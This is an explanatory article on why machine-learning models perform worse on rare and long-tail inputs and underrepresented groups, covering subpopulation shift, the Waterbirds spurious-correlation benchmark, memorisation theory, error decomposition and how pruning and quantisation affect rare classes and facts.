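# How AI models perform on rare and long-tail inputs, and what this means for fairness

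## What are rare and long-tail inputs, and why do they raise a fairness question?

Rare inputs are cases of a kind that appeared rarely or never in a model's training data. The long tail is the whole set of such kinds, which are individually rare but so numerous that they make up a sizeable share of what a system has to handle. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, illustrates the size of this share with Zipf's law, a pattern in which the second most common kind of item appears half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. If 50,000 samples are drawn at random from 50,000 kinds that follow this pattern, about 17% of the samples will be the only one of their kind. Models are often less reliable on such cases. This raises a fairness question when the cases come mostly from particular people, because those people get worse service than one would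 expect from the system's overall score.

### How an average can mislead

A classifier learns from examples that pair an input with the right answer, its label: a bird photograph with the word "waterbird", a chest X-ray with "pneumonia". The training distribution is the source of those examples, described by how often it yields each combination of input and label. A loss is a number for how wrong the model's answer is on one example, close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. Ordinary training adjusts the model's internal settings, written $\theta$, to make the mean loss over the $n$ training examples as small as possible:

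$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Average-loss training, technically called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), counts every example equally, so a kind of input that makes up 1% of the examples has 1% of the weight.

A group is a subset of inputs that share an attribute, a label or both. Women over 60, for example, are a group defined by attributes. Blond men are a group defined by an attribute (male) and a label (blond) in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs that researchers use to train models to recognise hair colour. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) reports 1,387 blond men among CelebA's 162,770 training images.

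Suppose now that one group makes up 95% of cases and the model is right on 98% of them, while another makes up 5% and the model is right on 60%. The average accuracy is

$$0.95 \times 0.98 + 0.05 \times 0.60 = 0.961,$$

or 96.1%. Nobody who saw only that figure would guess that the model fails the small group two times in five. In a thousand cases it makes 19 errors on the 950 people in the large group and 20 on the 50 in the small one, so a twentieth of the people bear just over half of the errors. The average also gives a developer little reason to act. Bringing the small group all the way up to 98% would add 1.9 points to it, and so would clearing up the last 2% of errors in the large group.

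These numbers are made up, but they are not extreme. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image model on Waterbirds, a dataset they built by placing photographs of birds on backgrounds of land or water. The model's accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% on the group where it was least accurate.

### Rare people and rare occasions

"Rare" covers two situations that call for different thinking. In one, some groups of people are scarce in the data. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (Erdman, Heller and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 180 public datasets of medical images. The 117 that gave enough information about age included 4,558 children among 489,743 patients, just under 1%, although children account for 4% of imaging examinations in seven US health systems. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) reports that dark skin makes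 up 14% of Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of photographs of skin conditions. Speakers of some dialects are another such group. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that language models often fail at reasoning tasks in African American Vernacular English that they solve reliably in standardised English.

Sometimes the situation itself is rare and could happen to anyone. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs from Waymo, the self-driving car company, for difficult and uncommon scenes. An automatic filter picked out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers discarded about 70% of those. The remaining 0.03% or so of the total included scenes such as a flock of birds on the road and a scooter falling in front of the car. For language models, the counterpart is obscure facts, such as a local statute, a minor historical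 figure, or an event from after the training data ends.

Badhe and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed definition of long-tail knowledge, and their own survey groups low-resource languages with last month's news. That grouping is reasonable for explaining why models forget things, but the difference between the two matters a good deal for fairness. A falling scooter is a rare input that does not single out any class of passenger. But a child's ordinary chest X-ray is routine for a paediatrician and rare only for a model trained on adults.

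Rare diseases fall between these two kinds of rarity. Anyone may turn out to have one, but the patient then brings it to every appointment. There are more than 7,000 rare diseases, and over 300 million people live with one, according to the Pan American Health Organization's summary *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly concludes*. The two kinds of rarity can also combine. If a finding appears in 1% of X-rays and an age band supplies 1% of patients, a collection of 100,000 images will hold about ten examples of that finding at that age. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) examines combinations of rare chest findings and patient subgroups. It concludes that an evaluation has to report how many cases each combination contains and how many of them the model misses, because methods that target rare findings as a whole do not establish which patients' findings go undetected.

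In both situations, rarity is relative to a dataset. As a working rule, *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) ranks the types of scene by frequency and treats whatever lies beyond the most common 80% as the tail. About 88% of the scenes in nuScenes, an established driving dataset, are from daytime, so driving at night counts as long-tail even though it is common in everyday life.

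A group is underrepresented when its share of the training data is smaller than its share of the cases the system will meet, so it need not be a minority. Women are the clearest example. *Artificial intelligence for cardiac imaging is ready for widespread clinical use*, a published debate, cites a review of 740 cardiovascular trials in which women made up 38% of participants, and models are trained on data with this imbalance. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) reports that broadcast and web recordings are skewed toward male speakers. A small group can also be at a disadvantage when its share of the data is correct. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) points out that if a group is 5% of the population, even a perfectly representative sample will probably produce a less robust model for that group, because the sample contains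 few examples of it.

### The same groups in different proportions

A little notation makes these distinctions exact. Let $P_g$ be the distribution of inputs and labels within group $g$. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, write the training data and the data met in use as two mixtures of the same groups:

$$P_{\text{train}} = \sum_g \alpha_g P_g, \qquad P_{\text{use}} = \sum_g \beta_g P_g$$

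The weight $\alpha_g$ is group $g$'s share of the data in training, and $\beta_g$ is its share in use. Each set of weights adds up to one. Subpopulation shift occurs when the two sets differ. Group $g$ is underrepresented when $\alpha_g < \beta_g$. For children in medical images, for example, $\alpha_g \approx 0.01$ and $\beta_g \approx 0.04$.

Now let $L_g$ be the model's expected loss on group $g$. Its expected loss in use is $\sum_g \beta_g L_g$, a weighted average. In the worked example, taking the error rate as the loss, the two groups have losses of 2% and 40%. With shares of 95% and 5% the overall error is 3.9%. With equal shares it is 21%, and if the system meets only the small group it is 40%. It can never be higher than that, since a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, and it reaches the largest term when all the weight sits there. Hence

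$$\sup_{\beta} \sum_g \beta_g L_g = \max_g L_g$$

Sagawa and colleagues make the same point geometrically. The possible group weights form a simplex (a triangle, if there are three groups). The overall loss is linear in the weights, so it reaches its maximum at a corner, where all the weight is on one group. A developer who wants protection against every possible mix of known groups therefore wants the model that performs best on its worst-served group.

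The corner, where every patient comes from one group, gives the error rate that applies to members of that group, however many other people the system serves. It is a far-fetched forecast of the system's overall error, since hardly any hospital will see patients from only one group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) allows for this by limiting how far $\beta$ may stray from $\alpha$ where there is good reason to expect proportions close to those in training.

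Jo and colleagues' more serious reservation is that the formula holds each $P_g$ fixed and lets only the proportions change. The smallest group in Waterbirds, waterbirds on land, has 56 training images, which may be a poor guide to what such birds look like in general. The formula also doesn't cover data from places outside the mixture. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) separates subpopulation shift from domain shift, and illustrates domain shift with a model trained on tissue slides from three hospitals and then applied to slides from a fourth.

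Training data with equal shares of every group works well, but some unequal mixes also work well. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) computed the accuracy of an idealised classifier for 117,649 training mixes of four groups, giving each group equal weight in the score. The balanced mix scored 0.921, and a tenth of all the mixes, including some substantially unbalanced ones, scored above 0.918.

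### Four basic types of shift

Proportions can differ between training and use in several ways. Yang and colleagues sort them by splitting an input $x$ into core features, which really determine the label $y$, and attributes $a$, such as the background of a photograph or the sex of a patient. Bayes' theorem then breaks the probability of a label into three factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

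The left-hand factor is the evidence from the core features, which stays the same from training to use. The middle factor is how strongly the attribute is associated with the label, and the last is how common the label is. Skewed data distort the last two.

A spurious correlation is a link between an attribute and a label that holds in the training data but not when the model is used. In the Waterbirds image dataset, most waterbirds appear over water, so a model becomes too confident that an image shows a waterbird whenever it detects water, and it does badly on the few waterbirds shown on land.

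Attribute imbalance means that some values of an attribute are much scarcer than others in training, whatever the label. Yang and colleagues find only this type in MIMIC-CXR, a collection of hospital chest X-rays, where the largest group makes up 22.6% of the training images and the smallest 2.6%. The model is then less confident on inputs with the scarcer values.

In class imbalance, one label is scarce, and the model tends to predict the common one. Pan and colleagues give the example of skin cancer diagnosis, where benign cases far outnumber malignant ones. The formal definition compares such training data with a test set in which the labels are equally frequent. Malignant cases are also rare in clinics, so a balanced test set does not match the mix of cases a doctor will see. Using one means deciding that a missed cancer should count for more than its frequency would suggest.

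Attribute generalisation occurs when a value of an attribute is absent from training but appears in use, so that $\alpha_g = 0$. For example, NICO++, a set of object photographs, has no training images for some combinations of object and attribute. The same problem can arise with data about people. Erdman and colleagues note that UK Biobank, a British research collection, excludes children by design, so a model trained only on its scans would have no training examples of children if it were later used on them.

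Real datasets usually mix the types, and Waterbirds has all of them except attribute generalisation. The distinction matters in practice because Yang and colleagues tested existing remedies and found that they helped with some types but not others.

### Who bears the errors

Every error harms or inconveniences someone, whether through a missed diagnosis or a voice command that has to be repeated three times. Rare inputs raise a fairness question because these errors may affect the same people again and again while the system works well for most others. Whether fairness requires equal error rates or the best attainable result for the worst-served group is a separate dispute.

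Other kinds of unfairness have little to do with how many examples a group supplies. Suresh and Guttag describe two imaginary engineers. One has a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's, and she reduces the problem by collecting more pictures of women. The other has a model that underrates female job candidates. Collecting more data on women doesn't help him, because his labels are ratings from biased human assessors. A language model may also treat women stereotypically, interpreting the same chest pain differently in a woman even when it was trained on plenty of text about women. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms* addresses this concern.

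Biased labels may well do more damage than having few examples of a group. Ceccon and colleagues tested this on seven datasets by deliberately corrupting the training data and leaving the test data intact. They measured the gap between groups in the true positive rate, the share of actual positives that the model classifies as positive. In a dataset on predicting high incomes, deleting all women from the training data widened the gap between men and women from 0.08 to 0.21. Relabelling a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners also produced a gap of 0.21, and relabelling all of them produced a gap of 0.55. In most of the other datasets, removing the disadvantaged group entirely made no significant difference.

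That result challenges the assumption that a model must serve a group poorly when it has few examples of that group. Whether it does probably depends on the task. Traits such as schooling and hours worked help identify high earners among women much as they do among men, so a model can learn the pattern from men alone. Children's hearts, by contrast, are larger relative to the chest than adults' hearts. Erdman and colleagues tested models trained on mostly adult X-rays to detect enlarged hearts on healthy children under 11. The younger the children were, the more often the models raised a false alarm.

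## Why does a model that is accurate on average fail on rare groups?

A model can do badly on a small group for several reasons, which often occur together. The group may have too little weight in the average loss that training minimises, or too few examples to learn from. The model may rely on a spurious correlation that does not hold for this group. The group's inputs may also carry less information, its labels may contain more errors, or the same input may mean something different than it does for other groups. Distinguishing these causes matters because collecting more data fixes only some of them.

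### Small groups have little weight

Training changes a model in many small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the mean loss. That direction is a weighted sum over groups:

$$-\nabla_\theta L = -\sum_g \alpha_g \nabla_\theta L_g$$

Here $L_g$ is the mean training loss in group $g$ and $\alpha_g$ is the group's share of the training data, so a group's influence on each step is proportional to its size. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, counts 3,498 landbirds on land and 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set. A change to the model that helps the second group and hurts the first lowers the mean loss across both groups only if the average loss on the waterbirds falls by more than 62 times as much as the average loss on the landbirds rises.

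Training on average loss does the most harm to rare groups when the model cannot fit all of its training examples. Sagawa and colleagues caused this by adding a strong penalty on large parameter values. The model then reached 97.6% average accuracy on the Waterbirds training images but only 35.7% on those in the worst group. Low accuracy on a group's training examples is the sign of this cause.

Large networks usually don't show that sign, because they can fit every training example. Once every $L_g$ is close to zero, the weights hardly matter, but they do matter earlier in training. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, tracked a network as it trained on Waterbirds and found that its response to the background alone settled much sooner than its response to the bird alone.

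They also proved when this should happen, using a mathematical approximation of how neural networks train. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training images in which the background matches the bird, and let $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ be the strengths of the background and bird features. The network learns the background first if

$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c$$

In Waterbirds, $\alpha$ is 0.95, so the background needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the bird for the condition to hold. If a quarter of the images were mismatched, it would have to be twice as strong, and if half were mismatched, the condition could never hold. When the condition holds, the model's expected loss on mismatched images, such as a waterbird on land, is above $\log 2$ early in training, which is worse than giving each answer a 50% chance, however easy the bird is to recognise.

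### Few examples give poor estimates

Suppose a clinic wants to estimate how often a certain shadow on an X-ray is a tumour, and the true rate is 30%. With records from 10,000 patients, the standard error of its estimate is $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7 / 10{,}000}$, or about 0.46 percentage points. With 100 patients, it is about 4.6 points. The error is ten times larger with a hundredth of the data because estimation error falls as one over the square root of the number of examples.

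A neural network estimates millions of quantities at once, and no formula that simple describes it exactly. Sagawa and colleagues nevertheless use the same rule as a rough guide to each group's generalisation gap, the difference between its error on training data and on new data:

$$\text{gap}_g \approx \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ reflects how flexible the model is. For the largest and smallest groups in Waterbirds, the rule predicts gaps that differ by a factor of about eight. In one model, which they trained with a strong penalty and with group DRO, the measured gaps were 1.0 and 15.4 percentage points. The rule got the direction right but was too optimistic about the smallest group.

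Other people's data can make up for part of the shortage. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model the expected loss of group $g$ as

$$R_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

The first term shrinks as the number of examples from the group grows, and the second shrinks as the whole dataset of $n$ examples grows. The last term is the error that remains however much data is added. The constants and the exponents $p$ and $q$ vary from task to task. Where the second term dominates, a model can serve a group well with few of its examples, which would explain why Ceccon and colleagues could delete a disadvantaged group from most of their datasets without a significant effect.

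If the formula's constants are the same for every group, the training mix that minimises average error contains a larger share of small groups than the population does. Each extra example from a large group adds little because the model already has many. So even a developer who cares only about average error may want to oversample small groups.

A shortage of examples also makes predictions unstable. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, suggest retraining the model on repeated random samples of the data and checking how much its predictions for each group vary. If they vary far more for one group than for another, more examples from that group will probably help.

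### Waterbirds and the background shortcut

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to isolate a spurious correlation. They put 95% of the waterbirds on pictures of oceans or lakes and 95% of the landbirds on pictures of forests. The training set has 4,795 images in four groups. The accuracies below come from a single training run by Kumar.

| Group | Training images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
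| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 99.7% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 93.6% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 77.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 57.3% |

A classifier that used only the background would be right on 4,555 of the training images, or 95%, but wrong on every mismatched bird. The shortcut is therefore a good strategy by the standard used in training. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on a spurious feature can lower the test loss when the test data have the same correlation as the training data.

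In the original experiment, Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network, ResNet50, until it classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. On new images, it scored 97.3% on average but 60.0% on the worst group. The same pattern appeared on CelebA (94.8% and 41.1%) and on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction (82.5% and 65.7%). On all three datasets, training accuracy for the worst group was at least 99.9%.

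Those training scores show that the finished model fitted both groups' training examples, so it had not sacrificed accuracy on the small group's examples to fit the large group. It classified all 56 training images of waterbirds on land correctly but misclassified two in five new ones, so whatever it used to classify the 56 did not generalise to other waterbirds on land. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, explain that a network can easily overfit a few exceptions by fitting their accidental details. The exceptions then do not stop it from adopting the shortcut.

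Shortcuts of this kind also occur in medicine. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier models that learned to detect a collapsed lung partly from the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat it. Those models did poorly on untreated patients, the ones a detector is supposed to find.

More data from the majority does not reliably stop a model from relying on a shortcut. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) describes a simulation with tissue slides in which the hospital of origin was a misleading clue to the diagnosis. The researchers kept the number of positive slides at 100 and added more and more negative ones. Accuracy averaged over the groups rose at first, as the model learned better features, but had fallen by the time negatives outnumbered positives thirty to one.

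Waterbirds is a deliberately extreme case. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that some of its labels are wrong, so some of the apparent errors may be correct predictions. Gaps in ordinary clinical data can be much smaller. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, report results for average-loss training on two sets of hospital records. On records of heart patients, accuracy was 95.1% on average and 93.3% for the worst group. On intensive-care records, it was 80.0% on average and 72.1% for the worst group.

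### Why larger models did worse

The obvious way to help a neglected group is to give its examples more weight. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) weighted the groups so that each counted equally, then varied the size of the model. Making the model larger than it needed to be to fit every training example (overparameterisation) improved average accuracy, as it usually does, but made the worst group's results worse.

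On CelebA, the smallest network misclassified 25.6% of new images in its worst group, while networks large enough to fit all the training data misclassified more than 60%. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, from a small model that still made mistakes on its training data. Models that fitted the training data perfectly had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%.

Their explanation is that large models tend towards whichever solution requires them to memorise the fewest examples. Suppose 300 of a dataset's 3,000 images have a mismatched background. A model that relies on the background has to memorise those 300 exceptions. A model that relies on the bird has no systematic exceptions, but birds can be blurred or half hidden. If the bird is misleading in one image out of six, the model has to memorise 500. The model therefore tends to rely on the background, which requires less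 memorisation, even though it will then fail on every new mismatched image. If half the images were mismatched, relying on the background would mean memorising 1,500 exceptions, and relying on the bird would require fewer.

The researchers proved a version of this for linear models. Memorising an example takes extra parameter weight, and training tends towards the solution with the least total weight. The extra weight needed to use the spurious feature grows with the number of minority examples, while the extra weight needed to use a noisier core feature grows with the size of the whole dataset. A small model cannot memorise the minority examples, so if it uses the background, it keeps getting them wrong. Those examples now count for more in the training loss, so these errors raise the loss substantially.

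This also explains why the extra weight did so little for large models. Once a linear model can separate the training data perfectly, long training leads to the same boundary with or without the extra weight.

Two further experiments support this account. When the researchers replaced the spurious feature in simulated data with noise, larger models did best on the worst group. They also discarded 96.6% of the CelebA training data so that all four groups were the same size. A large network trained on the remaining data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, well below the lowest achieved with the full dataset. This improvement suggests that a shortage of examples was not the only problem.

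The result applies to training with the groups reweighted, so it is not a general argument against large models. Under plain average-loss training, the same researchers found poor worst-group results at every size, and Pham and colleagues found that increasing model size did not hurt worst-group performance and sometimes improved it.

### Memorising single examples

Memorisation looks like the culprit in Waterbirds. Feldman argues that it is often necessary. He defines how far a training procedure $A$ memorises the label of example $i$ in a dataset $S$ by comparing models trained with and without that example:

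$$\text{mem}(A, S, i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{h \sim A(S \setminus i)}[h(x_i) = y_i]$$

A photograph has a score of 0.80 if models classify it correctly 95% of the time when trained with it and 15% of the time when trained without it. The average score over a dataset is expected to equal the generalisation gap. The 56 waterbirds on land have 100% accuracy in training and 60% on new images, so their average score should be about 0.4.

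Feldman's argument starts from classes made up of many distinct kinds of example, many of them rare. The class "bird", for instance, includes different species seen from different angles and in different surroundings. A training set of $n$ examples will contain many kinds exactly once. Some of these single examples belong to kinds with a frequency of around $1/n$, which are quite likely to appear again. Others belong to kinds so rare that they will probably never appear again, and some are labelling mistakes.

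It is impossible to tell from a single example whether it is useful or useless. Fitting a useless example does little harm, but ignoring a useful one means getting its whole kind wrong, so the best policy is to fit them all, including the useless ones.

In Feldman's Zipf's-law example, about 17% of the $n$ training samples are one-offs, and each one-off the model fails to fit adds at least $0.47/n$ to its expected error. A model that fits none of them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy, and even the best possible method has an error rate of about 15% here. Anything that limits memorisation, such as compression or privacy protection, may therefore reduce accuracy most for rare groups.

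The argument holds only if the rest of the data helps little with a kind of example the model has never seen, and if most labels are correct. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) questions how well such theoretical settings represent typical datasets, and warns that memorisation can hurt accuracy when many labels are wrong.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. They trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and gave each example a memorisation score by comparing the networks trained with it to those trained without it. This avoided the millions of runs needed to retrain a network once for every example left out. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of the training examples had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing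 these examples lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random.

The theory predicts more specifically that single training examples should decide how the model classifies particular test images. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which training on a memorised image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, involving 1,462 test images, 1,298 of which depended on just one training example.

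In CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, researchers found 1,015 pairs in which a training image strongly influenced the model's accuracy on a test image. When they removed those training images, accuracy on the paired test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. These test images made up less than 9% of the test set but accounted for nearly all of the drop in overall accuracy, from 76.1% to 73.5%.

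Some of this effect comes from how the datasets were built. Nearly all pairs with an influence above 40 points were near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, and CIFAR-100 has many near-duplicates. Outside a benchmark, a model will seldom receive an almost exact copy of a training image. But more than 80% of the pairs had weaker influence, and most of those showed similar-looking objects in unrelated photographs, as the theory predicts.

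Feldman's account and the Waterbirds result seem to conflict on whether memorising helps rare groups. I think the difference comes from what a model can learn from the rest of the data in each case.

In Feldman's theory, nothing else in the dataset would help with a one-off example, so the best a model can do is fit it. In Waterbirds, the 1,057 images of waterbirds on water show the same kinds of bird as the 56 on land, so a network that relied on the bird itself would not need to memorise those 56.

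The network does seem to learn what the birds look like. Hill and colleagues studied a repair that keeps the network's learned features and retrains only its last layer, which turns those features into an answer. The repair can work only if the features already describe the bird and the last layer relies too much on the background. Its success depended on the mix of groups in the data used for retraining. Retraining helped a great deal when that data was better balanced than the original training data, but brought no improvement when the imbalance was the same. The researchers had first suspected neural collapse, in which all training examples of a class end up with nearly identical features, dominated by the majority, but their measurements on four datasets did not support this.

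Kumar looked for traces of memorisation in a fully trained Waterbirds network by blurring its training images. The blur changed the network's answer for about 70% of the images in each mismatched group, but for only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Kumar interprets this as evidence that the network classifies the matched images by a shared rule and the mismatched ones by fragile individual details. The test does not quite establish that, because blurring removes fine detail and keeps broad areas of colour, so it probably damages the bird more than the background. A network that relied only weakly on the bird's shape would also switch to the answer suggested by the background. The experiment also covers only one dataset and one training run.

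### What more data does not fix

The floor in Rolf and colleagues' formula can be higher for one group than for another. Chen and colleagues show what goes into it by splitting a group's expected error into three parts:

$$\text{error}_g = \text{noise}_g + \text{bias}_g + \text{variance}_g$$

Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make from the available inputs. Bias is the extra error from a model too rigid to fit the group's pattern. Variance is the instability that comes from a limited sample, and it is the only one of the three that more examples of the same kind reliably reduce.

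Noise differs between groups when the inputs are less informative about some people than about others. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) gives the example of breast density, which varies between groups of women and can make cancer harder to diagnose. If the best possible predictor is right 90% of the time in one group and 70% in another, more data of the same kind will not close the gap. Chen and colleagues prove that a developer can then equalise the error rates only by adding information, such as another kind of scan, or by adding bias or variance to the best predictor. Adding bias or variance can mean making predictions worse for the better-served group.

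Wrong labels cause a different problem, because adding data with the same mistakes reinforces them. The harm depends on how easily the model can tell the groups apart. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (2023) reports an experiment in which researchers relabelled a quarter of one group's positive cases as negative. The errors did no significant harm when the classifier could not easily identify the group from the image, because it applied what it had learned from the other group's correct labels. When the groups were easy to tell apart, the model learned a separate, wrong rule for the mislabelled group, and its accuracy on that group fell.

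Such errors can arise without anyone making a mistake in the records. If doctors test one group of patients less often, a dataset that treats untested patients as healthy will contain more false negatives for that group. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) shows that this can create gaps in accuracy between groups, unless the groups have identical patterns of risk.

Finally, the same input can mean different things in different groups, as heart size on an X-ray does in adults and small children. Suppose 80% of adults with a certain measurement have a disease, but only 20% of children with that measurement do. A model that receives the measurement without the patient's age has to give all of these patients the same answer. If most of them are adults, it will answer "disease" and be wrong about 80% of the children. Adding children to the training data can at most change the answer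 to "no disease", which is wrong for 80% of the adults. If the model also receives the patient's age and is flexible enough to use it, the error falls to 20% in both groups.

To find out which of these situations they are in, developers can train the model on increasing amounts of data and plot each group's error. Chen and colleagues found that such learning curves fit a simple formula well:

$$\text{error}_g(n_g) \approx a_g\, n_g^{-b_g} + \delta_g$$

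If a group's error is still falling steeply as training examples are added, more examples should help. If it has flattened out well above the error for other groups, the developer should look for another cause. If a more flexible model lowers the error, that suggests statistical bias, meaning the original model was too simple. If it doesn't, the remaining possible causes are the labels and the inputs, and someone has to recheck a sample of labels or try an additional measurement.

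Estimates of $\delta_g$ are unreliable because, at realistic sample sizes, the falling part of the curve tends to hide the floor. A flat curve also can't be used to determine why it is flat, and a plausible explanation can be wrong. For example, chest X-ray models often differ in accuracy between men and women, and several studies suggested anatomy as a possible reason. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* describes later experiments on two widely used datasets which suggest that the gap has more to do with the data, possibly with label errors, recording quality or other characteristics that differ between the male and female patients. The cause matters because a hospital can correct label errors and poor recordings, whereas anatomy would have been a reason to accept the gap.

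## Do compression, privacy protection and synthetic data make rare inputs harder?

All three can make a model less accurate on rare inputs, sometimes with little change in its average accuracy. A developer may shrink a model so that it runs on a phone, limit what it can reveal about the people in its training data, or train it on text and images that an earlier model generated. Accuracy on rare inputs falls most when the compression is severe, or when generated data replaces the original data instead of adding to it.

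### What compression removes

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. Pruning sets some of them to zero, often the smallest. Quantisation keeps them all but rounds each one to one of a few values. Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, give the simplest version, in which the largest weight and the number of bits $N$ set the step size $\Delta$:

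$$\Delta = \frac{\max|W|}{2^{N-1}-1}, \qquad W_Q = \text{round}\!\left(\frac{W}{\Delta}\right)$$

Suppose the largest weight is 0.7. With 8 bits, the step is about 0.0055, so a weight of 0.04 hardly changes. With 4 bits, the step is 0.1, so the same weight rounds to zero. With 2 bits, the only values left are −0.7, 0 and 0.7. Better methods use a separate step for each small block of weights, and many tune the rounding on a sample of text, called calibration data.

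Compression slightly shifts the model's scores for every input. The top answer stays the same if its lead over the next-best answer is larger than the shift, and that lead is more likely to be narrow for rare inputs. Compression methods that use calibration data also preserve what matters for typical text, which contains few rare cases.

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks at each level of pruning on the ImageNet photographs. Removing half the weights lowered average accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, but 170 of the 1,000 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average. Removing 90% lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 72.6% and raised the number of such classes to 637. The losses in the classes that did worse were larger than the gains in those that did better. Rounding to 8 bits did less damage,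 with 119 or 144 classes differing significantly from the average change, depending on the method.

The researchers then picked out images for which the pruned networks' usual answer differed from that of the unpruned networks, and 85 people examined a sample. Of these images, 44% required a fine distinction, such as rock crab against fiddler crab, compared with 9% of other images. But 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others, and a changed answer on a mislabelled image may not be a loss.

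The evidence that pruning amplifies bias against groups of people is more mixed than summaries usually suggest. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) tested models that recognise blond hair in CelebA. Pruning 95% of the weights lowered average accuracy from 94.7% to 93.4%. The error rate rose more for older people (from 5.7% to 7.8%) than for younger ones (from 5.2% to 6.2%), which is consistent with pruning amplifying bias.

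The results by sex fit this pattern less well. After pruning, the share of non-blond men whom the networks wrongly classified as blond rose by half, compared with a 6% rise for non-blond women. But the men's share rose only from 0.9% to 1.4%, and the scarce group in CelebA is blond men, not non-blond men. The networks missed 63% of blond men before pruning and 68% after, while the share of blond women they missed rose more, from 19% to 27%.

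Results for speech recognition are also mixed. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) reports that pruning could widen a gap between groups without visibly lowering average performance, but only on one collection of recordings and only with the largest speech encoder. On English recordings from Common Voice, the ratio of error rates between accents barely changed, from 1.42 to 1.39. Pruning did not shrink an existing gap in any collection.

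### Rare facts

Two studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about what compressed language models forget. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 compression methods on three models, using questions about famous and obscure subjects. The compressed models were still more accurate on famous subjects, but they kept a larger share of their original accuracy on obscure ones. Of the questions one model had answered correctly before a light pruning, it then got wrong 19% of those about obscure subjects and 38 to 40% of the others. The pattern was less consistent on a second set of questions.

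*Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (Wang and Bagci, 2026) found that as compression damages a model, rare answers disappear first. Wang and Bagci tested eight models on capital cities, among other tasks, and counted how often each country and its capital appeared together in a very large open collection of text. The more often a pair appeared, the more damage a model could take before it lost that fact (median correlation 0.42). When a damaged model named the wrong capital, it usually named a more common one. As a check, they also asked for codes written into the prompt, which the models didn't have to recall from training, and frequency made almost no difference.

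The two results are compatible if the effect of compression depends on how common the answer is. Wu and colleagues sorted questions by how famous the subject was, but a question about an obscure footballer's nationality may well have a common answer, such as "Brazilian". A compressed model can still get such questions right by defaulting to common answers. Wang and Bagci statistically separated the effect of the subject's fame from that of the answer's frequency. Among countries mentioned equally often, compression did less damage to knowledge of the more common capitals. The fame of the country made little difference once they accounted for how common the capital was.

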